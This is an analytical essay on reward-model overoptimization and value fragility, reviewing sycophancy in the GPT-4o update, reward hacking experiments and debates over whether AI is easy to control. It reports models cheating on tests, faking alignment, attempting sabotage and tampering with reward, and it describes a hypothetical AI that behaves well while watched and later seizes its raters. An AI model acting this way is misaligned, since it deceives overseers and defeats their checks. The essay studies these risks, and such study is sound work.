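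This result limits Grace's argument that more data makes learned values safer. The proxy–gold experiments support her, but their labels were correct by definition. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and still predict sycophancy if the raters favour it. Fixing the problem requires different raters, different instructions or a correction to the reward. They derive the smallest such correction, a penalty of β log(m₁/m₀) on agreeing with false beliefs, applied whenever that value is positive. Using it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

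### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made a very widely used product sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update's changes, which included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also altered how the model used memory and recent data. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI says that each change looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

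Like the offline tests, the checks with testers and users failed to stop the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had asked testers to focus on tone and style and had not told them to look for sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off. But users responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, and OpenAI went ahead. After users complained, it began restoring an earlier version on April 28, three days after the release.

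The ratings and the complaints both came from people, but they measured different things. A thumbs-up records how someone feels when they read an answer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they may share any mistake the prompt contains. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts, so the episode fits the conjecture but does not test it.

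The case is only suggestive evidence about overoptimization, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account includes no curve of quality against divergence. The quick reversal supports Grace's view that people can correct flawed systems, at least when the flaw is obvious to users and the developer has kept the earlier version. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study would have had much less reason to complain, because they did not know the answers were wrong.

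### Training scored against checked answers

When answers are checked, a persuasive mistake still counts as wrong. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on yes-or-no legal questions with known answers. Their proxy was a hand-written formula, not a learned reward model. It rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right.

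On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% over the full training run. Nearly all of the drop came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The prompt told the model to put its answer last, and the software cut off any response that reached 256 tokens. Responses averaged about 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many may have ended before the model reached its answer. Sahoo and Shenk say testing the model with a higher limit would show whether it had also learned to avoid answering.

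They also measured accuracy on 84 questions at three points early in training.

| Training step | Reported KL divergence (nats) | Correct answers out of 84 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | 42 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.00198 | 37 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.00725 | 28 | 33.3% |

These figures come from a small sample and a single training run, so they are limited evidence of serious harm after almost no movement from the reference policy. The first drop is five questions, well within what chance could produce. The whole drop of 14 questions is about 2.2 standard errors if the two measurements are independent, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

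The reported KL divergences also look too small to explain the full drop in accuracy, if they cover whole responses. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K nats can change the probability of any outcome by at most √(K/2). True accuracy could then differ from the reference policy's by at most 2.2 percentage points at step 15 and 6.0 at step 45, so it could fall by at most about 8 points between those steps, half the measured fall. Either chance produced much of the drop, or the figures are averages per token, which training software often reports. Responses were about 136 tokens long at the start of training, so a per-token average of 0.00725 would mean roughly 1 nat per response, and a decline at that divergence would still be early but not extraordinary.

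The proxy left out correctness altogether, so the experiment provides little evidence about values that are slightly wrong. It is closer to Yudkowsky's examples of a missing value, and to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, than to the learning errors Grace has in mind.

Even an accurate standard can miss harm if it measures too little. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, training a simulated robot on a learned visual reward raised its success rate but also made it open the wrong drawer more often. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised successes by 13.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error. On a physical robot, training on the learned reward raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%. The success rate rose there too, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have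 missed the added failures.

The reward model looked accurate because most failures were obvious. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Wrong-drawer failures became more common because they scored well above the other outcomes they could replace, which is also why sycophantic answers became more common in Shapira and colleagues' analysis.

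Rewards based on checked answers have a similar gap. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a checker of final answers rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a sound derivation. Checking more answers would not close this gap, because both answers are correct.

Even a checked result can depend on a human decision about what the task was meant to test. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported in June 2026 that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how it scores attempts in which the model cheats. In an invented example, a model that solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30 has a success rate of 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator discards those attempts. METR's finding is about scoring a finished model. It involves no learned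 reward model and adds no data to an overoptimization curve.

### Whether there is a true standard to miss

All these comparisons assume that a right standard exists, even if raters and tests only approximate it. Agreement between raters gives some idea of how reasonable that assumption is. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, and labelers did on 72%. If every comparison has a right answer and people make independent mistakes, these figures imply that each person is right about 83% or 84% of the time.

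This simple model predicts that a majority vote of three labelers should agree with a researcher about 79% of the time. The actual rate was 77%, up from 72% for a single labeler. Researchers who discussed comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. Most disagreement about short summaries therefore looks like people making mistakes in applying a standard they share, although discussion can also produce agreement by making people conform.

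Raters can also agree with one another while applying a standard the researchers don't want. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarization project in which labelers rated the model's summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. More of the same labels would only have made the reward model better at predicting the labelers' ratings.

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in his series on Goodhart's law, Charlie Steiner argues that people have no single true value function for an AI to miss. Humans are physical systems, and working out what a person wants requires choosing how to model that person. A habit may count as a preference under one model and a mistake under another. Even complete knowledge of someone's brain could leave several acceptable models, each implying different values.

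Steiner uses the name Absolute Goodhart for the usual picture, in which an AI's values miss a fixed and tiny target. He proposes replacing it with Relative Goodhart, which compares different sets of inferred values with one another. These sets mostly agree in familiar situations and disagree in strange ones. He thinks strong optimization is dangerous because it can push the world into conditions where the idea of human preferences breaks down. An AI can also go wrong by modelling people in ways they would reject. Success means that the AI's values land somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of acceptable values, which resembles Grace's suggestion that human values describe a region rather than a point.

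Steiner's argument has little effect on the easier cases here, because he accepts that assuming people have true values works well when they are wrong about what optimizing a proxy will produce. A program that fails its tests is wrong under any reasonable model of what the programmer wanted. His argument matters more for cases like the GPT-4o update, where the same person might enjoy a flattering answer today and regret relying on it next month. Neither reaction automatically reflects the person's true values, though most people would think one should count for more than the other.

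One objection is that someone's values can be hard to identify even if a correct description of them exists. Another is that the problem may be harder if there is no true standard, since an AI would then have to handle disagreements between standards as well as errors in measuring them. Replacing a point with a region also does not settle whether values are fragile, because an optimizer can leave a region too. How fragile they are depends on the region's size and on how bad the outcomes just outside it are.

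Steiner's view suggests that experiments should score the same policies by several defensible standards and record when during optimization the scores begin to diverge. Wen and colleagues' results can be read as such a comparison, since quick approval and careful checking produced different assessments of the same training. In this case, few people would hesitate to trust the careful checking.

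## Whether a reward model's errors tell us about an AI's values

A reward model is used mostly during training. Once a developer releases the trained policy, any values the AI has are in the policy's own parameters. Value fragility is a claim about what an AI would do with those values. Overoptimization experiments measure the reward model's errors, so using them as evidence about value fragility requires a premise that connects those errors to the AI's values.

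The argument for fragility has four premises:

1. A learned score is accurate only near its training data.
2. Strong optimization leads away from that data.
3. An AI learns its values in a similar way, so they contain similar errors.
4. The AI will pursue those values without fresh correction from people.

If all four are true, a powerful AI will eventually steer towards outcomes that it values highly but people do not. How bad those outcomes would be is a separate question.

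The argument against fragility also has four:

1. Optimizing an imperfect score improves results before it makes them worse.
2. Better reward models lose less.
3. Developers can limit the optimization or renew the score.
4. An AI's values are dispositions in the policy, not a fixed score that the policy searches for loopholes.

Both lists are reconstructions. The writers discussed below defend or attack particular premises, and none of them puts either argument in exactly this form.

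### Errors near and far from the training data

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a 2023 dialogue between Eli Tyre and a more pessimistic interlocutor about Yudkowsky's claim that human ratings contain systematic errors and that an AI which perfectly maximized them would kill the raters. Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be so dangerous. The interlocutor answers that Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation". A score that is roughly right everywhere is safe, as the bound on the largest error implies, but a score that is roughly right in familiar cases and wildly wrong in others is dangerous.

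Tyre objects that optimization can go wrong in familiar cases too. When he was 20, he tried to maximize the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted towards lighter books, which are ordinary things to read. The interlocutor's own examples of bad ratings are just as ordinary. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95% of the day queueing, but the queues might make up only 30% of the memory. Suppose a minute on a ride is worth 10 and a minute in a queue is worth −1. The average minute is then worth −0.45, or 6.7 if the visitor weights the minutes by memory. An AI that planned outings to maximize remembered enjoyment could therefore do badly even in familiar situations.

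The premise that learned scores fail far from their training data understates how widespread their errors are, because they also fail in ordinary cases. But ordinary errors are easier to find. For example, Tyre could see what had happened to his reading, and a theme park could ask visitors how they feel while they queue.

Tyre also suggests that enough data might make a learned concept safe to optimize, even if the concept stayed imprecise. He imagines giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations. He would not mind if the AI concluded that happy people would be better off as computer emulations, because he thinks being emulated would not change the value of their lives, but he would be horrified if it filled the world with replicas that acted happy and felt nothing. He hopes the examples would settle every question that matters, such as whether people have to feel happy or only act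 it, and leave open only questions that don't.

This depends more on the variety of the examples than on their number. If everyone in the trillion examples is conscious, the labels give no evidence about whether consciousness matters, and another trillion like them would give none. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility in a million only if each answer eliminates half of those that remain.

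The interlocutor concedes that the result "might turn out alright" if people did manage to make an AI pursue the concept of happiness it had learned. The interlocutor expects an AI to learn a reasonable concept of happiness without any labels, and doubts only that training on ratings would make the AI pursue it. On this view, the accuracy of what an AI has learned about human values is not the main problem.

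It is hard to dispute that strong optimization produces responses unlike those in the training data, but this does not imply a loss. In the rent-seeking experiments, policies moved more than 100 nats from their starting points while average gold reward stayed nearly level. A loss requires optimization to reach responses that are scored too highly and that people dislike, and moving far from the starting point does not guarantee that.

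### Early gains and better reward models

Most of the experiments support the claim that gains come before losses, but an early gain can change which errors remain. Tyre points out that when people rate an AI's outputs, they penalize the misleading ones they notice and reinforce those they miss. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers are misleading and raters would notice 80 of them. If training eliminates those 80, the share of misleading answers falls from 10% to about 2%. But the raters' detection rate also falls, from 80% to zero, because they miss every misleading answer that is left. The raters would therefore not notice if further training made such answers more common.

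As an optimist could point out, the policy in this example is still much better than it was. A developer might reasonably stop there for that reason, but the early gain cannot show that continuing would be safe.

Another objection to the claim that better reward models lose less is that an AI could have badly wrong values even with a proxy–gold gap of zero. Tyre asks what would happen if the raters were omniscient. His interlocutor replies that high ratings and human happiness would then coincide in every training case, so training could produce an AI that wanted either. The two aims would lead to different behaviour only later, for example if the AI gained control of the software that records the ratings.

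Better reward models would still help. When ratings are flawed, an AI that pursues high ratings earns more reward than one that pursues happiness, so training favours the wrong aim. Perfect ratings would remove that advantage, and the aim the model ends up with would then depend on which is easier to learn.

### What reinforcement does to a policy

The connecting premise of the argument for fragility is that an AI's values contain errors similar to a reward model's. To test it, we need to look at what the reward does in training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms, the policy gives a response y and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

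Δθ = η · (r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y)

Here r(y) is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and η sets the size of the step. The last factor, ∇ log π(y), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more probable. The reward determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of a response the policy has already given, so training can miss a rare loophole. If the policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a loophole in each response, and training samples ten million responses, the chance of finding it even once is about 1%.

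In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues against assuming that reinforcement learning produces an AI that wants reward. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". In his example, a trainer presses a button each time an agent puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever computations led the agent to do so, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the agent was not thinking about the button, it had no desire for the button that the updates could strengthen. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and he does not expect reinforcement learning to produce one by default.

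He also rejects an appeal to convergence theorems, which prove that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume thorough exploration, but real agents do not try everything, partly because some experiments would destroy them. If the theorems applied to people, a person's learning algorithm would eventually make them travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug.

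If Turner is right, a reward model is part of the training that shapes an AI's values rather than an early version of those values, so the AI's values need not contain the reward model's errors.

However, the reward model's errors do reappear in the policy's behaviour. A policy trained to the optimum under a KL penalty reproduces all the reward model's mistaken preferences, because the ratio of its probabilities to the reference policy's encodes the reward model's scores. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the policies that explained how to look up a fact instead of stating it had clearly learned this error from their reward model.

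Turner can accept this. In a follow-up, he separates reward optimization from specification gaming, in which an AI finds an unintended way to produce highly rewarded output, such as writing the expected answers to a program's tests into the program. He thinks nearly all the misbehaviour people call reward hacking is specification gaming, which his essay was not about. The disagreement is then about whether a bad habit amounts to a value. A policy that pads its summaries because padding earned reward has a habit. It would have a value if it also looked for new ways to make text longer in situations unlike its training.

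Turner disputes the argument that reward optimizers are likely because training selects for high reward, pointing out that evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who care about many other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects.

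Turner's reply weakens the argument for fragility less than it may seem. It implies that an AI's values could be free of the reward model's errors, but also that they could be wrong in ways that inspecting the reward model would not reveal. For example, an agent that seeks red objects could earn perfect reward from a perfect reward model. Turner's argument therefore makes overoptimization curves weaker evidence both for and against the fragility of learned values.

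Turner's evidence that AI systems rarely want reward for its own sake comes from an Anthropic experiment called *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which gradually led Claude towards opportunities to rewrite its own reward function. He reports that Claude took one in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He notes that this experiment tests only for tampering. An AI could also choose ordinary actions because they bring reward, and researchers have no reliable test for that. Even an AI that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a stereotype about AI from its training data.

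Turner has also become less confident. In 2022 he argued that an agent would form other goals before it knew anything about reward. He now says he overlooked that language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer. He would count himself wrong if researchers published a system that chose reward over the task in more than 70% of clear choices, tried to influence the reward signal itself, and had not been given instructions or demonstrations to do either. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the essay, the writer Gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

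### How much an AI searches

Turner's essay concerns algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without giving it an explicit procedure for comparing plans. For other designs, he suspects that the main factor is how much of the agent's computation is search at runtime. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), he warns against building an agent that searches for the plan some evaluator rates most highly. Such an agent has a reason to find plans that fool the evaluator, whereas an agent that wants the task done does not, because fooling its own judgement would not get the task done.

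A cook who wants her guests to enjoy dinner thinks of five menus and picks the one that seems best. If one menu in a million would be awful but seem better to her than all the others, the chance that her five include such a menu is one in 200,000. If she compared a million menus, the chance would be 63%, even though her values and the flaws in her judgement would be the same. The claim that values are dispositions is therefore reassuring only if the AI does little search, or if it can recognize when its search has reached options it can't judge reliably.

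The dialogue's pessimist expects a great deal of search, on the view that an AI is generally intelligent roughly to the extent that it models the world and searches for plans that achieve some internal concept. Tyre is unconvinced because GPT-4 seemed fairly general to him, yet probably worked more like a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. A commenter on the dialogue finds Turner's arguments persuasive for systems trained like ChatGPT, but not for AI that works more like a brain or for software that lets a model gather and combine new information.

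The interlocutor also argues that a searching AI would end up pursuing its own concept of the rating process, because it gets more reward by following the ratings whenever ratings and human happiness point to different actions in training. On this account, the AI might, after its release, lock the raters into suits that force their fingers onto the thumbs-up button.

Tyre objects that training would penalize anything like that. The interlocutor replies that an AI in a simulated test would know that the real raters were watching and would punish it for mistreating the simulated ones. It would behave well in the test because it wanted high ratings from real people, and it would have the same reason to seize those people once it could.

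Small differences between ratings and human welfare could be enough to make an AI aim for high ratings if training worked like ideal statistical inference. Suppose the action with the highest rating differs from the one that is best for human welfare in 10,000 training cases, and each case shifts the odds by 1% towards the hypothesis that high ratings are the goal. Together, the cases shift the odds by a factor of about 10^43, enough to overwhelm almost any initial preference for a simpler value such as not hurting people.

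Tyre doubts that training works this way, because an AI might learn not to hurt people long before it understood how its ratings came about, and might then protect that value. He also thinks a safe AI has to generalize from penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing people to a broad rule against violating their bodily autonomy. Otherwise it might learn that stabbing people is wrong with a pine-handled knife and acceptable with a birch-handled one. But if it generalizes far enough to explain every rating, including the mistaken ones, it ends up with a rule about the rating process. He hopes training would stop between these extremes but admits he has no firm reason to expect it.

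Overoptimization curves do little to settle this. If the interlocutor is right, even small errors in the ratings would teach the AI to pursue ratings, so the harm does not depend on the size of the errors. If Tyre is right, an AI could keep a decent value despite errors that a best-of-n search would easily exploit.

### Whether people can keep correcting the AI

The argument for fragility also assumes that an AI will pursue its values without further correction. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute this in *AI is easy to control* (2023), which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. As Steven Byrnes quotes them in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), they compare training with the way evolved drives shape a child: "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." Most children absorb the values of their culture even though parents can influence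 them only from outside. Developers have more control over an AI, since they can adjust every parameter, choose what it reads and reset its memory to repeat an experiment.

Belrose and Pope also argue that training would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because the circuits that held the plan could do something more useful for the task. Mikhail Samin replies in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that an AI with quite different goals could understand that it needed a high score and get one. He argues that training would then improve its ability to score well without changing its goals.

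The REINFORCE update supports part of Samin's reply. The reward depends only on the response, so two policies that give identical responses get identical rewards, whatever reasoning produced them. If a plan never affects a response during training, the reward cannot penalize it directly. Belrose and Pope's remaining argument is that storing the plan uses capacity. The resulting pressure against the plan depends on how much capacity it takes away from the task, and that pressure could be small for a capable AI that used the same planning ability for everything.

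They also argue that values must be fairly simple, since children learn them within a few years. Samin agrees that a smart AI will easily learn human values, but says that understanding what people want does not make an AI care about it. Byrnes doubts that the simplicity of human drives is relevant to RLHF, because a reward model learns the preferences of adults, which are very different from the innate drives that helped form them. For example, an innate drive behind laughter might involve a few hormones and signals in the brain, but an adult's sense of humour is much more complicated.

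Byrnes mainly objects that the essay assumes future AI will resemble current language models. He finds many of its optimistic claims plausible for such systems. But an AI that kept learning as it worked, as people do, would change after every experiment, so earlier tests might no longer apply. People can also hold a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it.

Experiments with reward models partly support the idea that errors can be corrected. Collecting fresh comparisons over several rounds reduced overoptimization, mainly when each round restarted from the original policy. But correction also requires someone to notice the error, and the evaluators who had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage often missed errors. Samin raises the same problem with Belrose and Pope's proposal that each generation of controllable AI could help control the next. He accepts that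 this may work while the systems are weaker than people, but sees no argument that a weaker system could supervise one far more capable than any human.

A reliable method of limiting optimization helps only if developers use it, and the evidence that developers can limit optimization is much stronger than the evidence that all of them will. Byrnes would remain pessimistic even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, because he expects that some people, whether to make money, win a war or see what happens, will build AI that single-mindedly wants something.

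### A flawed reward that changed more than the task

Anthropic tested more directly whether flawed rewards lead to flawed values in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, using either extra training documents or a prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks they knew were exploitable, taken from Anthropic's own production training. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before its tests could fail.

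The model also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. In separate evaluations, it cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own study, it sometimes attempted sabotage. After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in conversation but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

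The researchers then changed the training prompts to describe cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

This is good evidence that an error in a reward can affect an AI's conduct well beyond the task where the error occurs, which supports the argument for fragility. But the effect did not simply reproduce the error, since a test suite that accepts a program's early exit does not assess how an AI responds to malicious users or whether it commits sabotage. Because the same exploitable rewards led to very different conduct under different instructions, the size of a reward's error cannot by itself determine how far an AI's values go wrong. That fits Turner's view that training strengthens whatever thinking led to the reward, because an AI may think differently when it cheats against instructions than when it cheats with permission,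 even if it writes the same code.

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, suggest that shortcuts spread because a model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and open to manipulation. The changed instructions make it hard to accept this as a complete explanation, since the model exploited the evaluator with or without them.

The study shows that this kind of spread is possible in realistic training, but not how common it is. The researchers chose exploitable tasks and made sure the model knew about the exploits. The reward also came from programming tests rather than a reward model fitted to human comparisons. A closer test would train policies against reward models of varying accuracy and observe them in tasks with no reward. If their conduct worsened as the proxy–gold gap grew, the gap would be evidence about their values.

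### From short answers to powerful AI

Predicting a powerful AI's behaviour from the 2022 curves requires extrapolating in several ways. Each limit of the experiments could bias the conclusion in either direction.

| Limit of the experiments | Why the danger could be greater than they suggest | Why it could be smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Short text responses | Errors have little time to accumulate, and a bad answer does no damage by itself | Nonsense can score well as text, but a plan has to work at each step, and people may intervene |
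| About 10 nats of best-of-n search | The search may stop before it reaches the worst errors | The real curve may level off where the fitted formula keeps falling |
| Policies too weak to manipulate the proxy | A stronger policy could work out how the scoring works and exploit it deliberately | A stronger policy starts with better answers and may need less optimization |

Evidence from short responses probably underestimates the harm that a reward model's errors could cause in an agent. The worst answer to a riddle is useless, and the reader can ignore it, but an agent that controls money or machinery can leave people much worse off than if it had done nothing. An agent's plan works only if each step does, which gives some protection against nonsensical plans but little against competent plans with bad aims.

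Search that stops at about 10 nats can't show whether gold reward would keep falling or level off under stronger search. Suppose best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats. Gao and colleagues' formula then puts gold reward at 93% of its highest gain by 10 nats. By 28 nats, the minimum for reliably producing a one-in-a-trillion plan, the formula puts it below its starting point by about a quarter of the highest gain. A curve that levelled off at 93% would look almost the same up to 10 nats but would still be at 93% at 28. Best-of-n also stays close to the starting policy, so it may miss errors that reinforcement learning could reach.

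The most worrying limit of this evidence is that the policies were weak. Gao and colleagues thought the 2022 policies were incapable of deliberate manipulation, and these policies came to exploit the reward model's mistakes through trial and error. The matching peaks of the larger and smaller policies are therefore no evidence about a policy that understands how its scores are produced. A more capable policy may also understand better what people want, but this makes it safer only if it acts on that understanding.

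Other features of the experiments make the danger look greater than it would be in practice. A developer can use a larger reward model than the 2022 proxies and update it with new human comparisons during training. These updates help less as the AI's work becomes harder for people to judge, because the new comparisons then contain more of the errors they are supposed to correct.
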